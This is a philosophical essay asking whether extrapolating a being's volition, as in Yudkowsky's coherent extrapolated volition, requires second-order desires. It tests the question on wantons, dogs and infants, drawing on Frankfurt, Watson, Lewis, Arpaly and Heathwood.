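# Does Extrapolating a Volition Require Second-Order Desires?

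## What it is to extrapolate a volition, and what second-order desires are

To extrapolate a being's volition is to work out what it would want if it knew more, thought better or reflected for longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explained the idea with a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B.

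Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Helping him requires imagining a slightly different Fred, who knows where the diamond is, and asking what that Fred would choose. People do this so easily that they just say Fred wants box B.

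Yudkowsky describes what is wrong with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and would have been happier with box B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and only guessed that it was A. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B. All four are true of Fred, so it makes little difference in his case which of them matters. For other beings, some can be true without the others. For example, it is easy to imagine a dog being disappointed, but harder to imagine it thinking back over its choice and wishing it had made another.

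All four descriptions leave out Fred's opinion of his own desire. Box B is still the answer even if he has never thought about whether it is good to want diamonds. If he had sworn off diamonds and was struggling to resist his desire for them, giving him box B might not help him.

Knowing Fred's volition does not settle what to do about it. One could tell him where the diamond is, let him look inside the boxes, give him box B, slip the diamond into box A, or leave him to his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, since people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in other lives for their own good. He measures the "distance" of an extrapolation partly by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. By that measure,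 the extrapolation from Fred to box B is very short. The measure has no obvious application to a newborn, because nobody can explain anything to one.

### Basic and instrumental desires

Fred wants box A only as a means to the diamond. His desire for the box is instrumental, which means that it depends on a belief about what leads to what and normally disappears if he gives up that belief. A basic desire is for something wanted for its own sake, so correcting beliefs about means doesn't remove it. The example treats Fred's desire for the diamond as basic. Most real people want diamonds for some further reason, such as money or somebody's admiration, so their desire for the diamond is also instrumental and would lapse if the stone turned out to be worthless. The chain of reasons ends at a basic desire.

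The diamond case is simple because the extrapolation holds Fred's aim fixed and corrects one belief about how to reach it. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives an example that needs slightly more than a corrected belief. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator, you find only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade. Knowing that there is no orange juice isn't enough to make that choice. You also need some idea of how your friend ranks lemonade against water or nothing at all. But you can get that from what he likes to drink, without asking what he thinks of his own thirst.

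### Extrapolating beyond the missing fact

Yudkowsky then considers a much harder request, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and we ask what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of schooling, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. This process could also turn him into any of several different people, who would write different code.

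An extrapolation like that needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". It takes a description of Fred's mind and the relevant facts, and returns what he would want. Calling a procedure volition-extrapolating does not make it so. Yudkowsky jokes about a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. The output might be definite, but it would have nothing to do with Fred. Anyone who tries to extrapolate a being that does not reflect runs some risk of a similar mistake, because it is tempting to add to the being whatever the procedure requires.

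Arbital lists three directions in which a single person's volition can be extrapolated: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. The diamond and lemonade examples need only more knowledge. Arbital's example for arguments is a person who wants revenge on a rival family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.

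The example for reflectivity is a person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of the goodness of his heart. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. The printout supplies a missing fact, like the location of the diamond, but the natural explanation of why it changes his mind is that he objects to acting out of bitterness. Another campaigner could read the same printout and carry on. Arbital adds that self-control raises the further question of which parts of a self ought to control which others.

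Yudkowsky applies these ideas in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and had improved in certain other ways, so far as their improved wishes agree. He expected to revise the proposal, and already called it obsolete in the 2004 essay that presented it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, and in a note added in 2023 Yudkowsky doubted that humans of ordinary intelligence should attempt it at all. The standard version extrapolates only humans who exist now. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* argues for including every sentient being instead. Anyone who accepts that argument has to be able to say what it would mean to extrapolate a dog's volition.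 This problem applies to each being individually and arises before volitions are combined.

### Desires about desires

Yudkowsky writes that people may want things they "don't want to want". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already introduced terms for this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

A first-order desire is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as food or a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Lecture notes from Pomona College on Frankfurt's paper give the example of a smoker who wishes he did not want to smoke. In Frankfurt's own example, a physician who treats drug addicts wants to want the drug because he thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He does not want to take the drug, and might sensibly make sure he could not get it if the craving ever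 came.

The physician's second-order desire is also instrumental, since he wants the craving for the sake of his patients. A desire of either order can be instrumental or basic. Fred's desire for box A is instrumental and first-order, because he wants a box. Someone who wants to be moved by kindness, and wants this for its own sake, has a basic second-order desire.

Frankfurt reserves the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. The physician has no second-order volition about the craving, because he does not want it to govern what he does. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to drive him does have a second-order volition. He must already have that desire in order to want it to drive him, whereas the physician can want to have the craving without having it.

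Frankfurt compares two addicts to show the difference this makes. Both have the same physical addiction, and both give in whenever the craving returns. One hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, because he wants that desire to move him. Both desires are literally his, but by taking sides he makes one of them "more truly his own", and he can say without absurdity that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

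Frankfurt calls the other addict a "wanton". He may have the same two conflicting desires, and he may think hard about how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. Whatever he does will leave him partly dissatisfied, because one of the desires will go unmet. Frankfurt does not even call him neutral, because a neutral person regards both desires as equally acceptable, and this man has no view of them.

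The paper also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. All three men take the drug, so someone who saw only that could not tell which was which.

A wanton is a being that has desires but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants, and may hold back from acting on one desire because another conflicts with it. A being that wants to have some desire, but never wants a desire to be the one that moves it, has a second-order desire and is still a wanton. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that drawing the line there is somewhat arbitrary, and that such a being would differ significantly from "brute animals". So an argument that requires second-order volitions may exclude more beings than one that requires only second-order desires.

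Second-order volitions can also be unreflective. A person may form them capriciously, and they need not express a moral judgement. Frankfurt says some people are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or struggle. Someone who never examines himself may therefore still have second-order volitions, so an unreflective adult is not necessarily a wanton.

Second-order desires are one kind of higher-order attitude, which is any attitude towards one's own desires. Frankfurt (2005) later described such attitudes as arising once we notice what we are feeling, when we may approve or disapprove of it and may want to stay as we are or to be different. Reflective endorsement means approving of a desire of one's own after considering it. A hierarchical account of the will is any view on which higher-order attitudes determine which desires are truly the agent's own. On such a view,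 it is fairly clear what the unwilling addict really wants, even though he never manages to do it. For the wanton addict, the only basis for an answer is the strengths of his two desires.

### The question and the beings it concerns

When we ask what a being "would want on reflection", must it already have attitudes towards its own desires?

Much depends on what "reflection" means, since the word covers two activities. One is thinking harder about the world, such as what is in the boxes, what the drug will do, or whether there is an easier way to get it. A wanton can do this, as Frankfurt says. The other is asking whether to be moved by one's own desires, which a wanton does not do. If "on reflection" means only the first, the wanton addict poses no special problem. The word "already" matters too, because a being with no higher-order attitudes now might acquire some during the extrapolation.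 Someone would then have to decide whether the result is still that being's volition or closer to the potted plant's.

Yudkowsky and Frankfurt both mainly have in mind a reflective adult, who has first-order desires, opinions about some of them, and the ability to follow an explanation. Any account of extrapolation has to work for such a person.

A dog wants food, warmth and company, and it seems to act on expectations about how to get them. If somebody moves the biscuits to another cupboard and the dog scratches at the old one, that looks a good deal like Fred asking for box A. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals that have desires as wantons. This is an empirical claim, and his support for it is slight. He says that no animal other than man "appears" to have the capacity to evaluate its own desires, and he cites no studies of animals.

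He places all very young children in the same class. The main difference between a newborn and a dog is that most newborns grow into people who care which of their desires move them. Yudkowsky points out that the infant's own mind does not contain this future, which comes from genes and human parents. An extrapolation that starts only from the infant's present psychology might therefore not lead to an adult human.

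Frankfurt says only that "perhaps" some adults are wantons, and he thinks that adults in general act wantonly more or less often. He attributes the wanton addict's lack of concern to either an inability to reflect or indifference to evaluating his own desires. An indifferent wanton, rare or not, is the most useful case to compare with the dog, because he can talk, plan, and understand if told that the diamond is in the other box. If extrapolation works for him but not for the dog, a lack of second-order volitions cannot be why it fails for the dog. If it fails for both, that lack becomes the likely explanation.

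## The argument that without higher-order desires there is nothing to extrapolate

Extrapolation might fail for both the dog and the indifferent addict because neither has a view about which of its desires should move it. The argument for this combines Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolation with Frankfurt's account of persons. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A being's volition is more than whichever of its desires is strongest.
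2. What makes a desire the being's own will, and not just the strongest force acting in it, is the being's higher-order attitudes towards that desire.
3. To idealize a being's will is therefore to idealize those attitudes, by working out which desires the being would want to be moved by if it knew more and thought better.
4. A wanton has no such attitudes.
5. So a wanton has nothing to idealize, and the phrase "what it would want on reflection" does not refer to anything in its case.

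The unwilling addict illustrates the argument. His strongest desire is to take the drug, but it would be odd to call that his volition, because he wants his desire to refrain to win. An extrapolation can start from that preference and ask whether he would keep it if he knew more, for instance about withdrawal. The wanton addict has no such preference. If Frankfurt is right about animals, a dog that wants both to stay by the fire and to follow its owner into the rain has none either. Asking what the dog's volition is would then be a mistake, like asking what a triangle weighs, and learning more about the dog would not help.

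Fred's choice between the boxes supports the first premise but not the second. His decision differs from his volition only because he is wrong about where the diamond is. The unwilling addict may have all his facts right, but his volition still differs from his strongest desire because he sides against that desire.

The fourth premise is imprecise, because a wanton lacks second-order volitions but could still have other higher-order attitudes. The argument is safest if it concerns only beings with no higher-order attitudes at all, which most people would assume is true of newborns. It must also assume that the being would not acquire such attitudes during the extrapolation. That is doubtful for the indifferent addict, who might start to care about his craving once he learned what it was doing to his family. It is more plausible for a dog, since learning facts would presumably not be enough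 to make it think about its own desires.

### What Frankfurt claims about animals and children

The fourth premise rests on Frankfurt's view that animals and very young children are wantons. Being a person, in his sense, does not depend on species. He thinks it conceptually possible that members of other species, even familiar ones, are persons and that some humans are not. He says people assume, "whether rightly or wrongly", that no animal is a person. If someone found a dog that wanted to be moved by its affection and not its greed, the dog would be a person, and this would not count against his theory.

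Wantons can reason about how to get what they want, so two of the improvements in Yudkowsky's proposal, knowing more and thinking faster, would help a rational wanton with something it already does. Frankfurt thinks that a person needs reason, because nobody could become critically aware of his own will without it, but that reason alone doesn't make someone a person.

Frankfurt also claims that wantons lack free will, which is the closest he comes to the argument's conclusion. He uses "will" to mean the desire that moves an agent to act, or would move it if it acted. Freedom of action is, roughly, being free to do what one wants, and an animal can have it when it is free to run in any direction it likes. Freedom of the will is being free to have the will one wants. The unwilling addict lacks it because he wants to be without the desire that moves him. The wanton addict also lacks it, but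 "by default", because there is no will he wants to have and so nothing for his actual will to match or fail to match.

The question of whether it is free does not apply to a wanton, because that question compares the desires that move a being with the desires it wants to be moved by, and a wanton has none of the second kind. "What would it want on reflection?" would fail in the same way if extrapolation made that comparison. But in Fred's case, extrapolation compares what he chose with what he would have chosen if he had known more. We can make the same comparison for a dog scratching at the wrong cupboard.

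By Frankfurt's definition, a wanton has a will, since a will is just a first-order desire that leads to action. He also does not deny that a wanton's desires are its own. The unwilling addict makes one of his desires more truly his, but both were already his, and the second premise claims more than that. Frankfurt does write that the wanton addict "has no identity apart from his first-order desires". This might mean that there is nobody for the desires to belong to. It could equally mean that the wanton is made up of its first-order desires, in which case they are as much its own as anything could be.

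His paper also has a different subject. It is about what persons are, when their wills are free, and how this bears on moral responsibility. He does not discuss who has interests or whose wishes anyone should consult. He says free will is worth having because it satisfies our second-order desires, and lacking it frustrates them. A wanton experiences neither that satisfaction nor that frustration. This doesn't show that a wanton can't be satisfied by being fed or frustrated by being cold, since these require only first-order desires.

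So the third premise is the one that has to be added to Frankfurt's theory. He explains when a will is free, and the premise turns this into a rule about what to idealize. Someone could agree with everything he writes about persons and still think that extrapolating what a dog wants just means correcting its first-order desires.

Yudkowsky's definition of CEV gives some support to the third premise. It includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which he explains as meaning that a person's volition should take into account only the desires that the person would want it to take into account. The procedure would therefore have to establish whether Fred wants a desire included before working out what his volition favours. A dog presumably has no wishes about which of its desires are included. That might stop the procedure, or it might mean that all of the dog's desires go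 through unfiltered. Yudkowsky wrote the rule for humans and does not say which.

The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich connects Frankfurt's distinction with idealization more directly in his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (the forum post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces the passage). Wantons, he writes, do not care what they want, whereas other agents can form a model of an idealized set of preferences. A smoker may prefer to prefer not to smoke, perhaps because he has thought about his life as a whole, and this preference then competes with his preference for smoking. But extrapolation does not require the being itself to form the model. We can form it instead, as we do when we imagine a better-informed Fred and say that he wants box B.

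### Support from Lewis's theory of value

Value theory offers a better reason to accept the third premise. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, sets out Lewis's answers. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when one has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means imagining vividly and thoroughly what it would be like. "We" are the people who share the relevant dispositions, who may include only the speaker.

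Together, these answers imply that something is a value for a single being if that being would be disposed to desire to desire it after fully imagining it.

The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to want it, so he does not value it. The second-order desire presumably has to be basic. Otherwise Frankfurt's physician, who wants to want the drug for the sake of his patients, would count as valuing it. To find out whether a life without the drug is a value for the addict, we would have to imagine him fully acquainted with such a life and ask whether he would then want to want it. So we would be idealizing a desire about a desire. This is the third premise, except that it concerns what a being values and not what it wills.

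The definition has nothing to apply to in a being that has no desires about its desires and would form none however vividly it imagined things. Such a being might want food very badly, and would perhaps want it even more after imagining it fully, but it still would not value food.

Lewis's theory supports the argument so well because he thinks that value comes only from psychology. He calls the theory naturalistic, partly because it "reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology", and subjective, because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. Someone who thinks that food is good for a dog regardless of anyone's attitudes can say what is good for the dog without asking whether it values anything. Lewis cannot, because on his theory a being's values consist in facts about its valuing, and there are no such facts about a being that does not value and would not value.

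Lewis also uses second-order desires to connect value and motivation conceptually, even though people often fail to want what is valuable. As Nolan explains, a person who does not desire something he values at least wants to desire it. When his desires match what he wants to desire, he will be motivated to pursue what he values.

But Lewis's definition depends on what a being would be disposed to value, not on what it values now. The indifferent addict might start to value sobriety if he imagined it properly, so it could be a value for him even though he has never had an opinion about his cravings. A dog that cannot form opinions about its cravings has no such disposition. Lewis's theory can therefore separate two beings that Frankfurt puts in the same class, and it supports the argument only for the being that cannot reflect.

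The theory also allows a dog's comfort to have value. By its definition, a dog's being warm and fed is a value if people would be disposed to value it. But it is a value because of human attitudes. A person who looked after a dog for this reason would be following an extrapolation of human volition, and the dog would be an object of that volition, as a painting or a forest might be.

The largest gap in the argument is that someone can accept Lewis's general approach but appeal to first-order desires instead of second-order ones. Nolan mentions a simple subjectivism on which what is good is what one desires in ideal circumstances, and Richard Brandt worked out a detailed account on which the desires that count are those that would survive full information. Such views can apply to a dog, since it desires things. The best reason to prefer Lewis's version is that people can be at odds with their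 own desires, as the unwilling addict is, and his first-order desires do not show which side he is on. A dog with no higher-order attitudes may have conflicting desires, but it does not disown any of them. Second-order desires are therefore needed for cases that a dog cannot be in, and it is not obvious that the requirement should apply to the dog.

### Three conclusions of different strength

If the argument is sound, a wanton has no extrapolated volition at all. People who find this too strong could instead hold that a wanton's extrapolated volition has no authority, or that it leaves too much undecided. Evidence against one of these three claims need not count against the others.

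#### No object

The claim that there is nothing to extrapolate means that "what the dog would want" refers to nothing beyond what the dog wants now. Leaving dogs out of an extrapolation would then be no more unfair than leaving out stones, although people might have other reasons to be kind to dogs. One clear case of a being with no higher-order attitudes whose desires could be corrected would refute the claim, provided the correction had a definite result that came from the being and not from whoever did the correcting.

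The dog that scratches at the old cupboard looks like such a case. It wants biscuits, and we only have to add to its mind the fact that they are now in the other cupboard. A defender of the argument could reply that this merely predicts what a better-informed dog would do, and that a prediction is not a volition. But we worked out Fred's volition in the same way. To count Fred's case but not the dog's, the defender would have to claim that Fred's volition is for box B only because he endorses his desire for the diamond, or at least could consider whether to endorse it, and nothing in the example suggests that.

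Evidence that dogs have desires about their desires would show that the argument does not apply to dogs, but it would not refute the premises about wantons.

#### No authority

Someone might accept that the dog would go to the other cupboard if it knew more, but deny that this is a reason to treat the result as the dog's own judgment about how things should go. Wilcox (2022) describes a common position of this kind in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*. It holds that animals' desires are not truly their own because animals cannot reflect on or endorse them, so changing an animal's desires does not in itself harm the animal. But the position also holds that it is good for an animal to be free to act on whatever desires it has.

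This has an awkward consequence for extrapolation. In Wilcox's example, a dog wants to go for walks until somebody operates on its brain, and then it wants to go out only once a week. If the dog's desires have no authority, someone who wants to satisfy the dog can either take it for walks or remove its desire for walks, and neither option respects the dog more. The only objections to the operation would be to its side effects, such as pain or poor health.

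Wilcox disagrees with the common position, arguing that an animal has some control over how its desires form, and that manipulation takes some of that control away and makes the new desires less the animal's own. If so, a being can own its desires to a greater or lesser degree without endorsing them, and the argument's second premise is false. Wilcox relies partly on the intuition that manipulating a wild animal's desires would harm it even if this were done painlessly while it slept and left it as satisfied as before. Many people will share this intuition, but it is not very strong evidence, because every real case would involve other bad effects, and it is hard to ignore them completely when imagining this one.

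There are two ways to refute the claim that a wanton's extrapolated desires lack authority. One is to show, as Wilcox tries to, that a desire can have authority without being endorsed. The other is to show that endorsement confers no authority, as Gary Watson (1982) suggests in *Free Will* when he calls higher-order desires simply further desires. The second would put the dog and the reflective adult in the same position, but it would not show that the desires of either have authority. If first-order desires have no authority either, the objection to extrapolating a wanton's desires applies to everyone's.

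#### No determinate result

The weakest claim is that a wanton's desires can be extrapolated, and may even deserve respect, but do not yield a definite answer when someone needs one. Telling a dog where the biscuits are settles where it will look, but not whether it would rather live with an anxious owner who is always at home or a cheerful one who is often away. An adult facing such a choice could ask what sort of life he wants to want, but a dog has only its desires for company and play, which may vary in strength from day to day.

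Yudkowsky names two ways an extrapolation can fail to give a definite answer. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the best prediction is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't get it. Neither requires second-order desires. For example, a dog is muddled if it whines to go out and then whines to come in as soon as it is outside.

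It is less clear that second-order desires would help. Yudkowsky thinks that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can reduce the spread, because there may be one thing the better person would predictably do. But it can also increase the spread if the person is unsure what kind of person to become. Frankfurt allows that second-order desires can conflict so badly that someone ends up with no preference about which first-order desire should win. In a passage quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, Stanovich writes that humans are often less rational than bees in the narrow sense of having consistent preferences. One reason he gives is that trying to bring first-order and second-order preferences into line can make the first-order ones less stable. By that measure, a being with only first-order desires may be easier to extrapolate than a person.

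Refuting the claim of indeterminacy would require showing that a wanton's first-order desires, together with the facts, settle the questions that matter for its life. If a comparison showed that reflective adults' extrapolations leave just as much open, the wanton's would still be indeterminate, but its lack of second-order desires would not be the reason.

A wanton's desires would still be a useful guide even if their extrapolation were highly indeterminate. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should not guess when an extrapolation is too chaotic, and that spread in the possible results should weaken a demand to act much more than a warning against acting. A dog's desires may not determine which of several comfortable homes it would choose, but they could still rule out one where it would be cold and hungry.

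## Whether a higher-order desire has more authority than a first-order one

The argument that a wanton has nothing to extrapolate relies on the premise that a desire is a being's own because of the being's higher-order attitudes. The unwilling addict makes this plausible, because it seems natural to say that he really wants to refrain. But his wish to be moved by the desire to refrain, rather than by his craving, is itself a desire he happens to have. If merely having the craving doesn't make it his own, it isn't obvious why merely having this wish would make the wish his own.

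### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires. Suppose the addict wants his desire to refrain to win but, because he admires people who live dangerously, also wants his craving to win. He may not care which of these second-order desires prevails. A third-order desire could settle the conflict, but he might be just as indifferent to his third-order desires, and so on at every level. Watson argues that because second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", including them in a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them a special place.

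The objection applies even if the addict has only one second-order volition. If that volition has authority because a third-order desire supports it, we also have to explain why the third-order desire has authority. If the volition needs no support, we have to explain why the first-order desire did.

Frankfurt had anticipated part of this. In his 1971 paper he wrote that the series of higher orders has no theoretical limit, and that perhaps only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop a person from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a person could end the series without arbitrariness by identifying decisively with a first-order desire, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, considers this solution makeshift and compares it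 to the rule against self-referential expressions that Bertrand Russell introduced to keep paradoxes out of set theory.

Watson's reply is more damaging. If a "decisive" commitment is just a refusal to move to a higher order of desire, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it is more than that, the desire gets its authority from the commitment, and a person can commit himself directly to a course of action. The addict can resolve to stay off the drug without forming any desire about his desires.

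### Frankfurt's later replies

As Rostbøll recounts in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) and conceded that a desire does not gain authority just by being of a higher order. He compared evaluating one's desires to doing arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the sum forever, but once he has no doubt about the answer, he can reasonably stop, because he expects every further accurate check to agree. In the same way, a person can stop evaluating his desires when no conflict or doubt remains. He then makes a decision, and the desire he decides on becomes fully his own.

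The comparison with checking a sum explains how it can be reasonable to stop, but further checks of a sum would agree because it has a right answer. Further checks on the addict's desire to refrain might confirm that staying off the drug is worth the effort, in which case the desire's authority comes from a judgment about what is worth doing. Or they might show only that he would go on having the same attitude, and a stubborn craving could pass that test too. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt does not analyse the decision in terms of desires. So even if a decision stops the regress, it does not do so by being a higher-order desire.

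Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes an objection from David Velleman, who compares deciding against a desire to repression. One of Freud's patients both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks the patient became ill because he tried to cut himself off from the hatred. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person who decides against a desire can remain aware of it. This answers the comparison, but the rejected desire still seems to be the person's own.

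Frankfurt changed his account again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), where he held that a person identifies with a desire if he has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes. It does not require him to approve of or decide anything, so there is no further attitude to ask about.

This stops the regress, but Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person looks much like a wanton, who also takes no stance on what moves him. Frankfurt tried to distinguish the two by requiring that a person's lack of interest in change come from understanding and evaluating his condition. Rostbøll cannot see how anyone could do that without taking a stance, which would start the regress again. Peeters adds that people can lose interest in changing themselves because they are depressed or bored, which hardly makes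 their desires more their own.

If contentment can give authority to a second-order desire, it is hard to see why it could not also give authority to a first-order one. A dog that wants to go out, and has no inclination to be rid of that desire, is satisfied with it in the sense that stops the regress. Frankfurt also requires an evaluation of one's condition, which the dog has not made. But he added that requirement to distinguish satisfied people from wantons, so it can't be used to show that a wanton's desires lack authority.

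Frankfurt's later lectures suggest a better reason for treating people differently. He says that humans, and probably only humans, can take part in what is going on in their minds while also standing back to observe it. Someone who has stood back from a craving has to decide whether to go along with it. On this view, endorsement repairs a separation that reflection has caused, which would explain why the addict's second-order volition matters so much. A dog that never stands back from its desires has no separation to repair, but it does not follow that its desires are any less its own.

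### Judgments about what is worth doing

Watson bases his own account on the distinction between desiring something and valuing it. He imagines a mother who has a sudden, momentary urge to drown her screaming child. She sees nothing in favour of doing it, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh.

Gary Watson distinguishes an agent's valuational system, the considerations that lead him to judge what he should do, all things considered, from his motivational system, the considerations that actually move him. The two overlap a good deal, but an agent acts unfreely when his motivational system moves him against his valuational system. On this account, the unwilling addict really wants to refrain because he judges refraining to be better.

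Watson thinks that people usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they want to be moved by. An addict who concludes that he should stay off the drug will normally also want his desire to stay off it to win, but that second-order volition gets its special status from the judgment. If this is right, the second-order volition is a by-product of authority, and it is a mistake to treat it as the source, as the argument about wantons does.

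One could also ask Watson why the judgment represents the agent. He answers that a person can reject some of his values only from the standpoint of his other values, and that rejecting all of them would leave him with no standpoint. This is a better place to end the questioning than a decisive commitment, because anyone who asks whether his values are worth having is already making a judgment of the same kind. But this answer applies only to beings that make such judgments.

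Watson writes that "brutes" have no evaluational system, "or so we normally think", and that only appetite and perhaps passion move them. Like Frankfurt, he offers no evidence. His account is easier for animals to satisfy than Frankfurt's in one respect, since a being could judge one thing to be better than another without having any idea of its own desires. It is harder in another, because he identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would articulate, in a cool moment, as defining a good life, and dogs can't articulate principles. Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have coherent life plans, so many humans would meet this standard only roughly.

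He also gives appetite a larger role than the contrast with judgment might suggest. People value some activities, such as eating for enjoyment, only because they have the appetite. Most of us would feel a loss if tasteless capsules fed us and abolished hunger. That feeling rests on a judgment that the appetite is worth having, which a dog presumably doesn't make. But there would be nothing to judge if people lacked the kind of first-order desire they share with dogs.

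### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt and Watson both side with the agent's considered view against a desire that opposes it. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly describes a case in which the considered view is the worse guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but believes, like everyone around him, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He searches for an excuse, finds none, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the opportunity comes, he cannot do it, and he decides that he must be weak-willed and bad.

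On Watson's account, Huck's real will is to turn Jim in, because he judges that he ought to. Frankfurt would presumably have to agree, if Huck wants his conscience to determine what he does. Huck's reluctance would then override his real will, much as the craving overrides the unwilling addict's.

Arpaly thinks this gets Huck wrong. On her reading, Huck repeatedly gets the impression on the raft that Jim is a person like himself, although he never draws that conclusion. His reluctance responds to those impressions, so he acts for the right reason without knowing that it is one. She calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". Jonathan Bennett thinks instead that Huck is just too soft-hearted to see a man in chains. But Arpaly's argument doesn't depend on what Twain intended, as long as there could be a boy like the one she describes.

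*Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder 1999) offers a general account of such cases. How much praise or blame someone deserves for an action depends on how well the beliefs and desires behind it fit into their whole personality. These fit well if they are deep and do not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires, whether or not the person endorses them.

Not every case of this type counts against Frankfurt. Arpaly, in a later paper also called *Moral Worth*, imagines Ted, who thinks drinking is immoral but buys a drink for a friend in crisis to help her relax and talk. As far as we can tell, Ted is happy to be moved by friendship. He may therefore have the second-order volition that Frankfurt requires, since such volitions need not be moral judgments.

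A defender of the hierarchical account could reply that Huck would endorse his reluctance if he understood his situation better, and that this hypothetical endorsement gives the reluctance its authority. This is the version that matters for extrapolation, which is concerned with improved attitudes rather than present ones. But Huck would endorse his reluctance because Jim is a person, and he was already responding to that, so the endorsement would recognise something that was already true of the reluctance. This seems to me a good reason to side with Arpaly, although it won't persuade someone who thinks a desire's authority simply consists in the fact that its owner would endorse it.

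The implications for a dog are less clear. Arpaly allows that if Huck had acted from a primitive mechanism, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes, he would not have been acting for reasons and would deserve no praise. Some people would explain a dog's devotion in the same way. Deserving praise for an action is also different from being entitled to influence what happens. Still, we can rank a dog's desires by their depth and integration without asking whether it endorses them. Its attachment to its owner may last for years and affect much of what it does, while its desire to chase a squirrel passes in a minute.

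### Attraction and mere disposition

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates the desires that matter from those that do not differently. A person desires something in what he calls the behavioural sense if they are disposed to act to get it. They desire it in the genuine-attraction sense if they find it appealing, are at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and tend to view it with pleasure.

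The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He gets no pleasure from this and has no purpose in doing it. He desires it only in the behavioural sense, and turning on a radio does him no good. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction counts towards well-being.

Heathwood thinks that a being can choose something without being attracted to it. The difference between choice and attraction separates a desire that matters to a being from a mere force acting in it, without appealing to second-order desires. A second-order desire can itself lack attraction. For example, someone may dutifully want to want to exercise but find no appeal in the idea. A dog's desire for its dinner seems to involve attraction, although the dog's choices alone could not prove this.

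Heathwood rejects the proposal that only second-order desires count towards well-being. He considers Derek Parfit's imaginary addict, who wakes every morning with a strong desire for a harmless drug and always has a supply. If the drug holds no appeal for him, he resembles the man with the radios. If it does, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him even if he wishes he did not have it, just as we benefit people by introducing them to a hobby they come to love. The wish to be free of the addiction still counts if the addict is genuinely attracted to being free of it, but only as one desire among others. Watson objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are just that, and Heathwood can accept the description.

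The comparison with a hobby also applies to Wilcox's example, in which somebody surgically removes a dog's desire for walks. If we benefit a person by giving him a harmless new enthusiasm, we presumably harm a dog by taking away one it could easily have satisfied, unless something equally enjoyable replaces it. That is a reason to walk the dog instead of operating, even if the dog has no opinion about its desire.

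Heathwood's theory supports only part of what an extrapolator needs. He counts a being's actual desires and rejects idealization, so he gives a reason to care about what a dog wants now, but not about what it would want if it knew more. In simple cases this makes little difference, because the dog at the wrong cupboard already wants biscuits. His theory is also about well-being, and something can be good for a being even if that being isn't entitled to decide the matter.

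Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, distinguishes these two things using another of Quinn's ideas. The "morality of humanity" is about promoting the welfare of others. The "morality of respect" constrains how we may treat rational agents, because they have the authority to direct their own lives even when they do it badly. Mogensen finds it plausible that many animals are protected by the morality of humanity but not by the morality of respect.

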